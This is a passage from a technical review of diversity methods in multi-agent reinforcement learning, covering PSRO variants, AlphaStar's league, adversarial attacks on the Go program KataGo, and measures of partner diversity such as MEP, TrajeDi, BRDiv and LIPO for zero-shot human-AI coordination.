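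Perez Nieves and colleagues use this game to show that an earlier diversity method, which trains agents to extend their existing wins and ignore their losses, can miss the fourth strategy entirely. Rock earns 1 against Scissors and the fourth strategy earns only 0.4, so an agent that plays Rock and concentrates on the opponents it already beats gains nothing by switching. Plain PSRO does find the fourth strategy, because that strategy is the best response to an even mixture of the other three.

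### Different behaviour or different results

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, distinguish behavioural diversity from response diversity. Behavioural diversity compares how often policies reach a given situation and take a given action there. Response diversity compares how well policies do against a range of opponents. Expected cardinality measures response diversity. Policies can differ greatly in one respect and only slightly in the other. For example, one wrong turn in a maze can lose the whole reward, while two very different attacks in football may produce the same number of goals.

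Their method rewards both. To measure behaviour, they train one network to imitate the output of another, random network on situations and actions that the old policies produce. Where the imitation is poor, the situation is probably new, so the policy in training gets a bonus for going there. To measure response, they treat a policy's payoffs as the coordinates of a point. The points for mixtures of the existing policies fill a region called the gamescape, and the bonus grows with the new policy's distance from it.

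Liu and colleagues tested each bonus in a game where players choose a point on a plane with several humps. A player has to stay near the humps and spread its choices over all of them to avoid being predictable. The table gives losses multiplied by 100. The last column shows how much the best mixture of each population lost to the strongest opponent in the test.

| Training method | Exploitability of the chosen mixture | Loss of the best mixture |
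|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| PSRO with parallel best responses | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Parallel, with response bonus | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Parallel, with behavioural bonus | 41.1 | 12.6 |
| Parallel, with both bonuses | 13.3 | 12.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement over plain PSRO comes from training several best responses in parallel, and very little comes from the bonuses. The behavioural bonus alone tripled the exploitability of the mixture the algorithm chose, but hardly changed that of the best mixture available. The population apparently still contained a good mixture, but the algorithm picked a bad one, much as it picks pure Paper when the population contains only Rock and Paper.

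Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability is an unfair test of a population. In their example, one player has Rock, Paper and Scissors, and the opponent's population contains only Rock. The equilibrium of this game is pure Paper, which has an exploitability of 1 even though the first player's population is already complete. The argument is sound as a point about populations, but deployment requires an actual mixture, so a good population is of limited use until the algorithm can find the right weights.

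Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a football simulator with 11 players per team, where computing either measure is impractical. Policies trained with both bonuses had the best goal difference against the built-in bots and won about 60% of games against policies from other methods. These results came after they had extensively tuned the bonus weights for each experiment.

### Wider payoffs can mean a worse population

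Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower population exploitability. This result challenges most earlier bonuses, which aim to enlarge the gamescape.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population with a larger gamescape can be easier to exploit. Suppose the opponent's population so far contains only Rock. A single policy that picks each move with equal probability averages 0 against it, so its gamescape is the single point 0. A population of Rock and Paper can average anything from 0 to 1 against the same opponent, so its gamescape is larger. But even the least exploitable mixture of Rock and Paper can lose an average of 1/3 per game to a new opponent, while the random policy still averages 0.

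The reverse can happen too. A population of Paper and Scissors already covers every payoff from −1 to 1 against Rock. Adding Rock, which draws with Rock for a payoff of 0, does not enlarge that range, but it completes the set and reduces population exploitability from 1/3 to 0. Both problems arise because the gamescape depends on which opponents are in the table, which contains only those found so far. Yao and colleagues add that a bonus for unusual payoffs can encourage an agent to lose on purpose.

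Their alternative, PSD-PSRO, measures distance between the policies themselves. They call the set of all mixtures of a population's policies its policy hull, and the bonus rewards a new policy for its distance from the nearest of these mixtures. Enlarging the hull can never increase population exploitability, since every old mixture is still available. In their experiments, PSD-PSRO produced less exploitable policies than earlier versions of PSRO.

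The guarantee is weak, however, because adding any policy to a population, even a terrible one, leaves all the old mixtures available and so cannot raise population exploitability. A fourth move in rock-paper-scissors that always lost would lie outside the hull of the other three and earn a bonus, but it would be worthless. The theory does not show that the most distant policy is the most useful one to add, or that the bonus is worth its training time.

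### What the bonus costs

A policy trained for payoff plus a diversity bonus is usually not quite a best response. Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conflux-PSRO* that trading reward for diversity fills populations with weak policies, and that exploitability then stays high until training has covered most of the possible strategies. In a complex game, that may take too long.

A chase in a small grid illustrates the problem. A person moves one square at a time towards a shelter, and a monster can move up to two squares in a straight line, so the person has to keep changing direction. Two of the three policies found so far do this for most of the way, but each eventually runs straight for too long. Switching from one to the other at the right square wins the game, so the population already contains the moves for a winning policy.

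Conflux-PSRO is based on such switches. It picks a few policies that have high weight in the current equilibrium and differ from each other, then trains a routing policy to choose among them at every decision. It then trains a single new policy to imitate the combination and adds that policy to the population. Conflux-PSRO had lower exploitability than plain PSRO, PSD-PSRO and two other versions in Leduc poker, the card-bidding game Goofspiel, and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, although the Liar's Dice figures are approximate.

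Conflux-PSRO still depends on diversity. It uses Yao and colleagues' distance to choose which policies to combine, and it includes a diversity bonus when training the imitation. When Huang and colleagues removed the bonus, results got considerably worse. Their experiments therefore support a narrower claim than their criticism suggests: a diversity bonus can weaken best responses, but a method that combines old policies needs those policies to be varied.

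Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare PSRO with and without Yao and colleagues' bonus more directly in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. They ran both versions for the same number of game steps under four rules for choosing the mixture. Two of these rules, AlphaRank and replicator dynamics, come from models of evolution. The table shows estimates of population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, early in training (19 million steps) and at the end (154 million).

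| Rule for the mixture | Early, no bonus | Early, with bonus | End, no bonus | End, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |

The bonus made results worse under all four rules early on, which fits Huang and colleagues' objection. By the end of training, it had clearly helped under two rules, equal weights and replicator dynamics, and made little difference under the other two. With only four runs per method, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The pattern suggests that a diversity bonus may hurt at first but help if training lasts long enough.

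Zhang and colleagues' own method, Global PSRO, reached 0.046, less than a third of the best figure in the table. It selects new policies by their estimated effect on population exploitability, rather than assuming that a different policy is useful. Each round, it draws several mixtures of the current population and trains a candidate response to each, using one shared network to save time. It then estimates what the population exploitability would be if each candidate joined, and adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent found by training during that estimate.

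Choosing carefully among candidates seems to matter more than generating them. When Zhang and colleagues generated the same candidates but picked one at random, much of Global PSRO's advantage disappeared. Adding a diversity bonus to the candidates' training helped mainly in Leduc poker and had small or inconsistent effects in other games. Global PSRO had no advantage in Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which a few policies already cover most of the important strategies.

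They also explain why some check of this kind is needed. They prove that for any rule that uses only payoffs within the current population, whether it measures diversity or strength, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. These games are specially constructed, so little can be inferred from them about how quickly PSRO typically reaches an equilibrium.

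### AlphaStar's league

The best-known use of varied opponents is AlphaStar, the program that reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its developers trained it in a league that kept frozen earlier versions of agents as opponents and included some agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Unlike a diversity bonus, training agents to find weaknesses rewards unusual play only when it wins games.

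Perez Nieves and colleagues cite one lesson from this work, that fixing an agent's weaknesses was more important than extending its strengths. The earlier method did the opposite in the game with the fourth strategy. The lesson fits the definition of exploitability, which depends only on the opponent that does the most damage.

The AlphaStar project also produced a payoff table for 888 trained policies, which later researchers have used as a test game. Perez Nieves and colleagues used their diversity bonus to bring exploitability in this game close to zero with fewer than 50 of the 888 policies, while other methods levelled off earlier. Liu and colleagues reported even lower exploitability from combining behavioural and response diversity. The "moves" in these tests are mixtures of finished policies, and no new StarCraft agents are trained. The tests show that a small, well-chosen set can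 represent a large population, but they don't show that a diversity bonus would have produced a better AlphaStar.

### Adversaries against Go programs

The league and PSRO both train opponents to find weaknesses, and the same technique can be used to test a finished program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned by self-play. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

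These adversaries do not play Go well, but they steer the game into positions that KataGo badly misjudges, typically involving a group of stones that forms a ring. The attack also works on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts can learn to carry it out without a computer's help. Such an adversary is an approximate best response to a population of one. KataGo's average results did not show how exploitable it was.

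*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then studied three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already begun using, starts a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The second alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, in case the old type caused the vulnerability.

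The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, and in the arms race it usually won more than 95% of games against each adversary it had trained with, if it searched at least a little before moving. The defences worked less well against new adversaries. The table shows some of the new adversaries' results and how much KataGo searched before each move. About 64 steps of search are enough for superhuman play.

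| KataGo's defence | Adversary | Search steps | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, to December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, to December 2023 | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, to May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

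The program with the new type of network also lost to ring attacks. The defences helped somewhat, since attacks on the defended programs became less reliable when those programs searched more. But the attacks still took little computing power. The separately trained adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat.

The arms race shows that adding opponents can do little for robustness when they all play alike. Each of the nine adversaries started as a copy of the one before it, and all of them used some version of the ring attack. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, in ways that make little difference to a human defender. KataGo learned to answer each version but did not learn a general defense. Copying similarly reduces variety in population-based training.

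Tseng and colleagues say their results expose a lack of diversity in training and a lack of defences that generalise efficiently from few examples. They suspect that self-play is at fault, because an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may never punish a shared mistake. This is plausible, since two copies of KataGo that both misjudge rings have little reason to build them. But none of the three defences replaced self-play with a population of differently trained opponents, so the experiments do not show whether such a population would have fixed the weakness.

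## Diversity as difference in behaviour

To reward diversity, a training method needs a numerical measure of how different its policies are. The most direct measures compare what the policies do, either action by action or over whole trajectories (the full sequence of situations and actions in an episode). Liu and colleagues observed in 2021 that reinforcement learning had no consistent definition of diversity, and the common measures disagree even about two policies that choose between two actions. For training cooperators, the main weakness of these measures is that they can count differences that don't matter to a partner.

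### Entropy and divergence at one state

Suppose n policies face the same state. Policy i chooses action a with probability πᵢ(a), and the average policy chooses it with probability π̄(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a). MEP, the method mentioned earlier that rewards a population for varied action choices, uses the entropy of the average policy, or population entropy:

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a) ln π̄(a)

Population entropy is 0 if every policy always picks the same action, and highest if the average policy picks all actions equally often.

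A method called TrajeDi, short for trajectory diversity, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, which measures how far the individual policies are from their average. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) gives the form for a single state and uses it as a bonus in training both a population of agents and a population of partners:

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ πᵢ(a) ln [πᵢ(a) / π̄(a)]

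If a population has two policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right, the average policy gives each action a probability of ½. The population entropy is −½ ln ½ − ½ ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is also ln 2, because each policy gives its own action a probability of 1 and the average policy gives it ½.

Now suppose both policies flip a coin. The average policy is the same as before, so the population entropy is still ln 2. But each policy now equals the average, so every ratio in the formula is 1 and the divergence is 0.

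The gap between the two measures is exactly the randomness of the individual policies:

H(π̄) = average entropy of the individual policies + JSD

For example, if one policy goes left 90% of the time and the other 10%, the population entropy of 0.693 consists of 0.325 from randomness within each policy and 0.368 from disagreement between them. Population entropy can therefore increase even when all the members have the same policy. Randomness in a training partner can still help, as E3T's noise did, but it doesn't supply a second convention.

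### Rewarding the entropy of the average policy

Zhao, Song and colleagues proposed MEP in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. They wanted to reward both randomness and disagreement, so they first defined population diversity as the average entropy of the policies plus the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence over all pairs of policies. For policies p and q, the KL divergence is Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)].

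Population diversity is awkward to use as a reward. If one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, the KL divergence between them is infinite, because each gives the other's action a probability of 0. The number of pairs to compare also grows with the square of the population size. Zhao and colleagues proved that population entropy is never larger than population diversity, and they used population entropy as the substitute because it has an upper limit and takes much less computation.

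To train the population, the program repeatedly draws one policy at random and lets it play with a copy of itself. At each step, the policy receives

task reward − α ln π̄(a)

where α sets the weight of the bonus. Actions that the population rarely takes earn more. With α = 0.01, an action with an average probability of 0.5 earns a bonus of 0.007, and one with an average probability of 0.05 earns 0.03. Once the population is ready, the program trains a cooperator with it, choosing more often the partners with whom the cooperator scores badly. Zhao and colleagues used five policies and kept three checkpoints of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play.

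Acting at random is an easy way to earn this bonus. In a game of 400 steps with six possible actions, a completely random policy in a completely random population would earn a bonus of about 7 points at α = 0.01 and about 36 at α = 0.05, compared with 20 points for a soup. The table shows the population entropy that Zhao and colleagues measured in three of the five kitchens.

| Weight of the bonus (α) | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
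|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.878 | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 0.840 | 1.079 | 1.151 |
| 0.04 | 1.122 | 1.460 | 1.791 |
| 0.05 | 0.996 | 1.703 | 1.791 |

With six actions, entropy can be at most ln 6, or about 1.792, and the populations in Counter Circuit nearly reached this limit at the two larger weights. Five deterministic policies could reach at most ln 5, or about 1.61, so some of the entropy came from randomness within individual policies, though the measure does not show how much.

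In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.04 in Forced Coordination and to 0.01 in the other four kitchens. At 0.01, the bonus raised entropy only modestly in Counter Circuit and not at all in Coordination Ring. Even so, cooperators trained without the bonus scored lower with the human proxy. The bonus seems to have helped, but these figures don't establish that it did so by making the populations more varied.

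MEP scored higher with the human proxy than self-play, population-based training with copying, Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi in all five kitchens. It also beat a version that rewarded population diversity directly, which suggests the more stable substitute was worth using. In a test with people, MEP had the highest average score across the kitchens, about the same as two people playing together.

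The self-play and population-based scores in the comparison with people came from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study, which makes the comparison less direct. Fictitious Co-Play had only 10 seeds here, compared with 32 in its original experiments. MEP had only five, so the result still supports the claim that MEP needs fewer partners.

### Divergence between trajectories

In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) apply the Jensen-Shannon divergence to whole trajectories. They argue that comparing actions state by state is inadequate for games with several agents, where the right action can depend on everything a player has observed so far. They replace the probability of one action with the probability of a complete trajectory. The probabilities of chance events in the game are the same for every policy, so they cancel out of the ratio of trajectory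 probabilities.

TrajeDi trains the cooperator c and the n population members together, to maximise

J(c, c) + Σᵢ [J(c, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + α × JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

Each member has to play well with itself and with the cooperator, while the last term favours differences in behaviour between members. MEP finishes training the population before the cooperator starts training, so nothing encourages its members to be compatible with a common partner.

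Lupu and colleagues tested this on a one-move game in which player 1 picks one of ten rows and player 2 picks one of ten columns. The reward is 1 for column 1 with either row 1 or row 2. Each row from 3 to 10 earns a reward of 1 with the column of the same number and 0.02 with an adjacent column, provided that column is also between 3 and 10. All other combinations earn 0. As in the lever game, separate self-play runs may settle on incompatible combinations.

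Each TrajeDi population had two members. They can differ and still share a perfect partner only in column 1, because one can learn row 1 and the other row 2. The diversity term therefore steers the whole group towards column 1, where agents from separate runs are compatible whichever of the two rows they learned.

The experiment compared 50 TrajeDi populations with 50 populations trained without the diversity term and 50 individual self-play agents. All three groups reached the best possible self-play score. In cross-play, the TrajeDi cooperators also reached it, while the other two groups scored only slightly above chance. The populations without the diversity term did no better than the individual agents, so adding a common partner did not by itself improve cross-play.

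However, the game suits the method well. In the lever game, no partner can coordinate perfectly with two members that pull different levers, so TrajeDi's bonus doesn't encourage them to choose the safe 0.9 lever. Zhao and colleagues later found that MEP learned faster than TrajeDi on the row-and-column game.

Comparing whole trajectories can overstate small differences in long games. Suppose two policies take the same 100 actions except that one turns left and the other right at step 50, with no lasting effect. Neither ever produces the other's trajectory, so their divergence is ln 2, the highest possible value for two policies. Lupu and colleagues therefore included an adjustable discount, γ, separate from the discount on rewards. At γ = 1 the measure compares complete trajectories, and at γ = 0 it compares each action separately and averages over the steps. In this example, the divergence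 at γ = 0 is (ln 2)/100, or about 0.007.

This adjustment did not help TrajeDi in Overcooked-AI. Zhao and colleagues tried γ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and got the best results with 1. They also point out that TrajeDi needs to reweight the trajectories of one policy to estimate what another would do. Each weight is a product over many steps, so it can become extremely large and make training unstable. MEP avoids this by considering one action at a time.

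Lucas and Allen note that TrajeDi had better cross-play scores than Other-Play in a version of Hanabi, but that TrajeDi's developers had to change the game's rules to make the computation feasible. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds on TrajeDi by training several populations, each with different extra rewards for guidance. The final agent takes the action that most of the resulting cooperators choose.

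### Volumes and average distances

Diversity via Determinants (DvD), a method from 2020, measures the volume that a population occupies in a space of behaviours. It describes each policy by a list of numbers, such as its actions in a sample of states. It then fills a matrix K with the similarity of every pair of policies, where 1 means identical, and computes the determinant of K. For two policies with similarity k,

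det K = 1 − k²

The determinant of K is 1 when the policies have nothing in common. It is one of the volume measures that fall to 0 if even one policy duplicates another, because two rows of K are then equal.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, average the distances between pairs instead:

SND = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs i < j

The distance d(i, j) is the average Wasserstein distance between the two policies' action probabilities, which is roughly how far probability must move to turn one policy's distribution into the other's. It works well for robots, whose actions are often continuous quantities such as speeds. If one robot chooses speeds ever closer to 1 and another ever closer to 2, their Wasserstein distance approaches 1, while their KL divergence grows without limit. Bettini and colleagues compare policies only in situations that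 arise when the agents act. They criticise DvD for sampling states at random, since a policy's behaviour in states it never met in training may be meaningless.

The table compares all four measures at one state with two actions. For the determinant, similarity is the overlap between two policies' action distributions, and for System Neural Diversity, the distance between the two actions is 1.

| Population | Population entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Determinant | System Neural Diversity |
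|---|---|---|---|---|
| One always left, one always right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Two coin-flippers | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two always left, one always right | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.67 |

A cooperator needs the same two responses for the first and last populations, yet every measure rates the last one lower.

Bettini and colleagues intended their measure, SND, to fall when agents duplicate each other. They tested this with simulated robots that had to reach assigned goals. When half the robots had one goal and half another, SND fell from 1.49 with two robots to 0.81 with eight. When every robot had its own goal, SND stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5 as the number rose from two to eight. Because SND does not rise with the number of distinct behaviours, it is a poor guide to how many conventions a partner population covers. Two partners with different conventions score the same as twenty, provided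 every pair differs by the same amount.

SND was designed for teams whose members act together, and the evidence linking it to robustness also comes from teams. In one experiment, two robots joined by a bar with an off-centre weight had to pass through a gap. Robots with separate policies earned the same reward as robots that shared one, but had a much higher SND and coped better when the researchers added noise to their observations. Robustness to noisy observations may have little to do with robustness to unfamiliar partners.

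### Hidden labels and grids of behaviour

Lucas and Allen's method, Any-Play, trains one agent to play in many styles instead of training many agents. This agent, the specializer, receives a random label z that its partner can't see, and earns a bonus if the label can be inferred from its behaviour. The partner, the accommodator, learns to infer the label and respond to the corresponding style.

The bonus comes from a method for teaching a single agent varied skills without a task reward. A second network guesses the label, and the agent receives

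ln q(z) − ln p(z)

where q(z) is the probability that the guesser gives to the correct label and p(z) is the label's probability before any play. If there are two equally likely labels, one for always going left and one for always going right, a good guesser is certain and the bonus is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2. If both labels lead to coin-flipping, the guesser can do no better than ½ and the bonus is 0. These are the same values as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the match holds in general for an ideal guesser that sees the actions and equally likely labels.

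*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) uses a similar bonus for pairs of agents that rearrange objects. Its guesser takes as input the situations that result from the agents' behaviour, whereas TrajeDi compares action probabilities. Two action sequences with the same visible result would therefore add little to the bonus. This would avoid rewarding some trivial differences, but agents could still be rewarded for taking different routes.

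In Hanabi, Any-Play came close to the best methods in self-play and in cross-play between agents trained with the same algorithm. When paired with agents trained with different algorithms, it did better than the other methods Lucas and Allen tested. Lucas and Allen did not compare it with TrajeDi or Fictitious Co-Play, so the result doesn't show whether hidden labels work better than separate partners.

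In quality-diversity search, the designer defines difference by choosing a few features of behaviour and dividing their possible values into a grid. In a kitchen task, the features could be how many onions a chef carries and how many soups it serves. The algorithm makes a random change to a stored policy, runs the new version and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. If that cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower score, the algorithm stores the new version there. The final grid contains the best policy found for each kind of behaviour.

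Because policies compete only within their own cell, a mediocre policy with an unusual style can survive. This is useful in a partner population, since not all people are experts. But someone has to know in advance which features matter. Canaan and colleagues had generated varied Hanabi agents with genetic algorithms and hand-written rules. Lucas and Allen make the related complaint that these rules depend on expert knowledge of Hanabi and don't transfer to other games.

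### When divergence slows learning

Large differences between policies can also make learning less efficient. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in robot control, with thousands of simulations running in parallel. One policy, the leader, learns from its own experience and from that of several followers. The followers explore different behaviour, so the program weights each of their samples by

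probability of the action under the leader / probability under the follower

If the policies are similar, these ratios are close to 1 and the samples have similar weights. If the policies differ greatly, a few samples can receive almost all the weight. For example, four samples with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 are about as useful as one sample. The training algorithm clips extreme ratios, which keeps updates small but can bias them.

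Shitanda and colleagues prove that the average distance of the ratio from 1 is at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence between follower and leader. Their method therefore limits that divergence. It also adds a bonus for followers that a second network can tell apart, because otherwise they might all behave much like the leader. With both, the robots learned faster and performed better than with several existing methods, including one that did not limit the divergence.

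The argument about wasted samples concerns exploration by a single learner rather than the choice of partners. A cooperator learns from its own actions and does not treat its partners' actions as samples of what it might have done, so the argument does not apply to it. The argument does apply to methods that reweight one policy's experience to train another, and Zhao and colleagues raise a concern of this kind about TrajeDi.

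### Two chefs who carry onions

In a spacious kitchen, one chef might carry onions to the pot along the top wall and another along the bottom wall. Neither picks up a dish, so each needs a partner who serves the soup. A cooperator that works well with one will work well with the other, as long as the chefs stay out of its way.

These chefs are different by nearly all the measures. Where their routes split, one always turns upward and the other always turns downward, so the population entropy and the divergence are both ln 2. Their complete trajectories never match, so their TrajeDi score at γ = 1 is the highest possible. Lowering γ reduces the score but keeps it above 0. The determinant and SND are also above 0, and in Any-Play the guesser could identify the label from the chef's first turn. A quality-diversity grid puts both chefs in one cell if its features are onions carried and soups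 served, but in separate cells if one feature is the route.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) makes this objection to TrajeDi and to a method that separates policies by KL divergence. Such measures don't use the task reward, so they can't show that different routes serve the same purpose.

They can also miss differences that matter. Suppose two chefs act identically until one picks up an onion and the other picks up a dish. That choice may determine which job is left for the partner, but at γ = 0 it counts no more than a pointless turn.

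A difference in the chefs' routes is trivial in a spacious kitchen but decisive in Coordination Ring, where both chefs have to go round in the same direction. Action probabilities alone cannot distinguish these cases, because doing so requires knowing how well each chef scores with different partners.

Variety in routes gets the cooperator used to unfamiliar positions, but a population has a limited number of policies. If four of MEP's five policies are different ways to carry onions to the same pot, only the fifth can train the cooperator to work with a partner that tries to serve.

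## Diversity as incompatibility between partners

Differences between partners are useful for training a cooperator if they require different responses. Task reward can be used to test this. If the two onion-carrying chefs swap partners and the teams still deliver as many soups, the difference between the chefs' routes doesn't matter.

In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call partners superficially different if the same best response works well with all of them. In their example, two agents earn a reward by meeting at one of two landmarks. A group of partners that all take winding routes to landmark A can have more varied trajectories than a group in which some walk straight to A and others straight to B, but only the second group teaches a cooperator to meet partners at either landmark.

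### Scoring a cross-play matrix

Methods based on this idea look for policies with high returns in self-play and low returns in cross-play with each other, an approach called cross-play minimisation. Suppose three policies have the following returns:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A simple score for a pair of policies adds their two self-play returns and subtracts their two cross-play returns. A and B score 10 + 10 − 9 − 9 = 2, while A and C score 10 + 10 − 0 − 0 = 20. A cooperator that has learned to play with A gains little from training with B but a lot from training with C. The score must include self-play returns because two policies that never finish the task also have a cross-play return of 0.

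*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* derives a similar score from a model of deployment. Suppose a designer keeps a set of policies and can use whichever one works best with each stranger. Adding a new policy n raises the expected return by at least

p(n) × [J(n, n) − max J(n, m)]

where the maximum is over the policies m already in the set, and p(n) is the probability that a stranger plays like n. If the set contains only A, adding B is worth at least 1 × p(B) and adding C at least 10 × p(C). Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the training objective leaves them out. An incompatible policy can then get a high score even if no stranger would ever play that way.

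The game Blind Bandits shows the advantage of measuring incompatibility over comparing actions. Two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. They earn a reward S if player 1 starts with left and player 2 ends with left, whatever their other choices. They earn a different reward, G, only for one exact combination of all six choices. Many different policies earn S and are all compatible with one another, but none of them works with the policy that earns G.

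Over ten runs, a method that rewards differences between action probabilities almost always produced two policies that earn S, while cross-play minimisation consistently found one that earns S and one that earns G. A second policy that earned S in self-play would also earn S in cross-play with the first, so the difference between its two scores would be zero. Ordinary self-play usually misses G too, because random play reaches G only once in 64 attempts, compared with a quarter of the time for S.

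### BRDiv and LIPO

BRDiv, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues' method, trains each partner together with its own best response. Let Cᵢⱼ be the return when partner i plays with the best response trained for partner j. A general form of the objective is

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ [(Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)]

The first sum rewards partners that do well with their own best responses. The second rewards the loss from swapping those best responses between partners. The original version has α = 1.

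Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul's method, LIPO, appeared in 2023 and subtracts the cross-play returns directly. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, compare it with BRDiv. In their worked examples, its objective amounts to

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ − α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ

With α = 1, this is the simple score used above. The two objectives behave differently when α is large. At α = 2, LIPO gives policies A and B 20 − 36 = −16, which is lower than the 0 that two useless policies would get. BRDiv gives them 20 + 8 = 28, because it increases the weight on self-play along with the penalty on cross-play.

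Rahman, Cui and Stone saw this problem in practice when large values of α made LIPO produce policies that failed even with their intended partners. The best α they found ranged from 0.08 to 8 across four tasks, so LIPO needs careful tuning. LIPO also trains all its policies at once, which *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) identifies as a possible source of instability, since each policy's target changes as the others learn.

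Rahman, Fosong and colleagues tested BRDiv on three two-agent tasks. In Cooperative Reaching, both agents must stand in the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and two of the corners are worth more than the others. In a foraging task, they must lift three objects together, in any of six orders. In Simple Cooking, they prepare and serve a dish of tomatoes and carrots. The researchers compared BRDiv with TrajeDi at five discount settings, with Any-Play, and with partners trained independently. They used the same method to train a cooperator on each population, then tested each cooperator with hand-written partners and with partners from all the methods.

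In Cooperative Reaching and foraging, the BRDiv cooperators did significantly better than the others in both tests. Across all populations, the BRDiv score correlated strongly with the cooperator's return when paired with hand-written partners (0.77 in Cooperative Reaching and 0.80 in foraging). Populations trained with other methods that happened to get high BRDiv scores also tended to produce good cooperators. This supports the measure itself, although the researchers deliberately chose tasks in which different partners need different responses.

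BRDiv did worse than some of the other methods in Simple Cooking. Its partners finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps, while Any-Play's took 30 to 35 and TrajeDi's took between 53 and 233 at the three middle discount settings. The slower partners sometimes stopped working or kept moving the same item back and forth, which taught the cooperator to finish the job alone. This was useful because many of the hand-written test partners could do only part of the task. An objective that rewards high self-play returns excludes these slower partners, whereas Fictitious Co-Play gets them from its earlier checkpoints.

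### Minimum coverage sets

Low cross-play returns are only a rough guide to whether a population covers the responses that a cooperator might need. Rahman, Cui and Stone define a coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner. The set is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In a task where agents have to meet in one of four corners, the minimum coverage set consists of four policies, each going to a different corner.

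They show that BRDiv and LIPO can score a worse population above one that covers this set. Their example is a version of Cooperative Reaching in which agents can also earn something in different corners:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A population of four partners should include one that goes to each of the four corners. The next table compares this population with one that has two copies of the partner that goes to A and two of the partner that goes to B.

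| | All four corners | A and B twice each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of self-play returns | 36 | 40 |
| Sum of cross-play returns | 48 | 40 |
| LIPO score | 36 − 48α | 40 − 40α |
| BRDiv score | 36 + 120α | 40 + 160α |

The population with duplicates gets a higher score for every positive α, so tuning α cannot solve the problem. Partners C and D earn less in self-play and are partly compatible with A and B, so duplicating A and B scores better on both objectives. A cooperator trained on that population never learns to go to C or D.

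Rahman, Cui and Stone's alternative, L-BRDiv, maximises the sum of self-play returns under constraints. Each partner must earn at least τ more with its own best response than with any other in the population, and each best response must earn at least τ more with its own partner than with any other. In the example, they set τ to 0.5. Partners C and D easily meet the constraints, since they earn 8 with their own best responses and at most 6 with others. Duplicate partners fail because they earn the same when they swap best responses.

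The algorithm gives each constraint a weight that grows while the policies violate it and shrinks once they satisfy it. Training therefore stops pushing cross-play returns down when the gap is large enough, whereas BRDiv and LIPO keep rewarding lower cross-play returns no matter how large the gap is.

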